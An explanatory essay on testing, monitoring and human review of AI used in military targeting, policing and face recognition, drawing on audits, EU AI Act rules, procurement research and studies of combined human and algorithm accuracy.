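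To test a system for bias between groups, developers need to know who belongs to which group, and privacy law often restricts such data. A 2026 amendment to the European Union's AI Act relaxes these restrictions. Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. They may not share the data with others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

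Armed forces would find this harder in a war zone. A list of local people by ethnicity or disability is dangerous if an enemy gets hold of it. The Intercept reported in 2021 that the Taliban had seized American biometric devices in Afghanistan. Paid volunteers, like those in the British tests, are a safer source of data, although they can't reproduce how people behave under fire.

### Limits, monitoring and retraining

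Developers can test for brittleness by holding back all the images from one condition, such as a region, instead of a random set. If they have images from five regions, they can train on four and test on the fifth. A random test set would include all five regions, so developers would learn little from it about how the system would perform in a sixth. The US Air Force's missile-detection system shows that such tests can work, since it failed on images from a new camera angle while still reporting high confidence.

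A limit on use, such as grounding a detector in snow, needs no new software, but it covers only known weaknesses.

Monitoring is meant to catch the rest. Staff take a random sample of outputs each week, establish the right answers and compare the error rate with the one from testing. If the sample is too small, they can miss a real increase. Suppose the rate was 5% in testing and has since risen to 12%. In a sample of 200, staff would expect about 24 errors instead of 10, far more than chance would usually produce. In a sample of 20, they would expect two or three instead of one, which could easily happen by chance. Where nobody can establish the right answers, staff can track the number of alerts, though this is a cruder signal. At the invented border post, staff should have called the developers when the system produced 28 alerts in one night, against about four in summer.

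When monitoring finds a problem, the usual remedy is retraining, which can cause a new one. Training a model on snowy terrain changes many of the same numbers it uses for desert terrain, so it may perform worse in the desert. Developers therefore have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones. An army that retrains a model overnight, as American staff did in 2022, has little time to do both.

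### A second pair of eyes

One simple way to strengthen review is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people that tested this and similar methods. People using these methods accepted wrong advice less often than people who were simply shown the advice with an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so busy staff would probably press to have them removed.

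This doesn't work for a list of recommended targets, because being on the list is already the advice. Another method comes from airport security, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An armed force could similarly add sites it knows are protected to the queue and count how many its reviewers reject. Unlike an approval rate, this would measure the quality of the review directly, though the force would need a very reliable way to remove the false targets afterwards.

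Adding another approver is the more common response, but it can let more errors through. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches half of all errors. Two equally careful reviewers whose mistakes are independent would miss 25%. If each is less careful because the other is also checking, and each catches only a quarter of errors, together they would miss about 56%, compared with 50% for one reviewer alone.

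In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. The policies can also make a faulty system easier to defend, since an agency can point to the person who signs off. Green wants agencies to show that their oversight works before they adopt a system, but few current rules require this.

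### Weapons reviews and purchasing

The main legal check on new weapons is Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This duty binds only parties to the protocol. The United States is not a party, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

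*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) identifies two further gaps. The protocol doesn't define "new", so it is unclear whether a retrained model needs another review. It also doesn't define a weapon, means or method of warfare, and some military software may fall outside all three. A program that recommends targets might therefore escape review, even if it affects more strikes than any single missile. States also rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell how often one has stopped or changed an AI system.

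The two researchers see purchasing as the better opportunity, because that is often when people decide how staff will oversee a system and how much it must be tested. SIPRI published their report in February and presented it to diplomats in Geneva on 3 March. The researchers draw three requirements from existing law and policy. Buyers should ask whether they need AI for the job, be able to test a supplier's claims independently, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. They also ask states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and test procedures.

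Safeguards vary between countries. Ukrainian units can buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products. These reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details of it are public. The country's digital ministry has said it does not intend to regulate AI in defence. In Britain, each military command has a senior officer for responsible AI, and in November 2025 the defence ministry began a pilot that tests models against its own benchmarks. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how states apply their commitments when they buy in a hurry.

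Chicago's experience with ShotSpotter shows why independent testing matters. The system uses microphones, software and human reviewers to detect gunfire. Its maker advertised 97% accuracy, a figure that relied on police customers to report mistakes. The city's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after only 9.1% of them. Many of the other alerts may have been for real gunfire, because shooters tend to leave before police arrive. Even so, a buyer who saw only the 97% figure would have had little idea how rarely officers would find evidence of a gun crime.

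Buyers also lose the lessons of earlier purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommends that the Pentagon and three other agencies require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically, and all four agreed. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* gives the example of FEMA, the US disaster agency, which could not share some of a model's maps with its partners because it hadn't obtained the rights when it signed the contract. A weapons contract that omits similar rights could keep an outside tester from seeing the data.

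### The Pentagon's responsible AI office

In 2021 the Pentagon adopted six tenets for responsible AI, on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring, and in 2022 it set 64 tasks to carry them out. GAO reviewed progress in its report of 14 October 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to sort out problems across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told auditors that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had in that period.

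The auditors also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, including automatic target recognition. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

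Ten of 378 projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, which are non-binding guidance in a memo. Unfilled posts don't prove that a weapon is unsafe. The answers about monitoring are the most worrying, because monitoring is the safeguard against conditions nobody thought to test.

The department has also changed what it means by "responsible" AI. Its January 2026 strategy, as GAO describes it, says responsible AI should use models free from suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons was one such restriction. The Pentagon's independent testing office has also lost staff. According to Legis1's summary of another audit, cuts and reorganisation have affected the office's oversight of 173 weapon programmes.

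### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act is stricter on paper, but it leaves out armed forces. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. A police force could therefore claim the exemption for a system it uses only to protect national security. Verfassungsblog warns that national security is hard to separate from public security, which ordinary police work protects. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption somewhat, since a face search system bought to find spies should lose it once officers also use the system to find burglars.

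The dates for police and border guards changed in 2026.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans, including most live face recognition by police in public places | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including many used by police and border guards | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030 |

The ban on live recognition has exceptions, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. The duties for high-risk systems largely overlap with the four types, including on data quality, robustness, logs and human oversight. The European Union postponed these duties because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. A force that installs a system before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design has until August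 2030 to comply.

One of the postponed duties addresses wrong matches by barring anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification until two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police and border work, so it may not apply where a wrong match does the most harm. The Act also requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level of it.

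### The case for using AI

The people these systems would replace or assist are often careless and short of time, though critics sometimes compare the systems with someone careful and unhurried. According to the Innocence Project, an American group that works to free wrongly convicted people, mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about 69% of 375 convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed an aid worker's car around Kabul for hours and then killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force investigation blamed confirmation bias and poor communication.

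Software might have prevented a deadly mistake in October 2015, when an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the list of protected sites, but according to the military's investigation, the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list. Their aiming system pointed at an empty field, so they chose a nearby building that seemed to fit the description of their target. A minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to headquarters. Staff there had the list, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's.

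A computer can reliably compare two sets of coordinates almost instantly, at any hour. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, an American research organisation, proposed going further, with software that would detect civilians arriving after planners had estimated the likely harm, or recognise a red cross on a roof. Such tools seem among the best uses of AI in war, because a false alarm usually causes only a delay and a correct one can save a hospital. But they can still fail, and a list check would not have saved the school in Minab if the list, like the target database, was out of date. Preventing the Kunduz strike would also have required only a simple program connected to the right screen, so that case does little to support software that picks targets.

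Face recognition can also help clear people. Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man, was charged with vehicular homicide after a crash in which he said he had been the passenger. A passer-by had pulled him out of the car, but nobody knew the man's name. In 2022 Conlyn's lawyer used Clearview AI to search for the man's face with a picture from police video, found him, and got a statement that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat. Prosecutors dropped the case.

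### People, software and both together

Researchers have compared people and software most directly at matching faces. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of photographs and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. Four algorithms scored the same pairs. The measure below is the chance that a pair showing the same person gets a higher score than a pair showing different people, so guessing would give 0.50.

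| Who compared the faces | Median score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| People with a natural talent for faces | 0.83 |
| Facial reviewers, who do quicker comparisons at work | 0.87 |
| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | 0.96 |
| One facial examiner combined with that algorithm | 1.00 |

Combining an examiner with the algorithm also worked better than combining two examiners, probably because people and software find different pairs hard, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes. The test had only twenty pairs, so a perfect score doesn't mean that such a team never errs. Algorithms have also improved a great deal since 2017, which leaves examiners with fewer mistakes to correct.

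More importantly, the examiner and the algorithm judged every pair separately, and the researchers combined their scores afterwards. In police work, the software usually searches a database first, and an officer then looks through the faces it has picked out, all of which resemble the suspect. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested that arrangement with software that screens passport applications. People reviewing its lists of candidates made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specially trained examiners did 20 percentage points better. British police say a trained operator checks every match, but the value of that check depends on whether the operator's skill is closer to that of the passport officers or the specially trained examiners.

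Seeing the machine's result first also makes a person's judgment less independent, and the combination worked because the two judgments were independent. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) found that people rated two faces as more alike when the faces were labelled as belonging to one person. It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human.

Results from other fields are less encouraging about teams of people and AI. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the software, but when the software was better, the team tended to do worse than the software alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task can tell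 when to ignore the software, while people who are worse at it also overrule correct answers.

This result is awkward for rules that require a person to approve every decision. If software became clearly better than its reviewers, their changes might make the decisions less accurate. There would still be reasons to keep reviewers, such as having someone who is accountable for the decision or who knows something the software was never given. But accuracy would be a reason to limit what they may change, or to train them better.

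Software paired with a trained and independent examiner probably identifies faces better than people alone, and ordinary officers working alone would probably do worse than either. Nobody has published a comparable test for targeting. Analysts reportedly recognised objects better than the Maven software did, but the reported figures don't measure how the two performed together or how many civilians either would have harmed.

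### Why the average is not enough

Even a good comparison of accuracy would not settle which is safer. In a hypothetical case, an army has to sort 1,000 buildings, 50 of which are protected sites such as schools and clinics.

| | Protected sites recognised | Military buildings wrongly marked as protected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that marks nothing as protected | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95% |
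| A cautious analyst | 45 of 50 | 60 of 950 | 93.5% |

The software is more accurate, but it would expose every school and clinic to attack. A comparison requires counting each kind of error separately and considering its consequences.

A comparison with people working alone also has to count how often the system is used. Suppose detectives compare photographs by eye in 200 cases a year and name the wrong person in 10% of them, which makes 20 people. The force then buys software that is wrong in only 2% of cases, but because searching is now easy, detectives use it in 2,000 cases. Police solve many more crimes, but 40 innocent people become suspects instead of 20. Whether the software is worth using depends on whether the extra cases are murders or stolen bicycles, and on what officers do before they arrest anyone. Similarly, in war, a lower error rate could come with more civilian deaths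 if it led commanders to attack many more targets.

Police forces that use the same AI system can also all make the same mistake. For example, 20 forces might each try to identify the same blurred picture, with a 2% chance that any given search points to one particular innocent man. If 20 examiners work independently, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them names him, but the others will almost certainly disagree. If all 20 forces use the same software and database, there is a 2% chance that every search points to him and a 98% chance that none does. The average number of false matches is 0.4 either way, but 20 identical results look like overwhelming confirmation, although they are one mistake repeated. A shared fault is easier to repair, because one new algorithm corrects every force's searches, but harder to notice, because no force gets a different answer that might make the others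 check.
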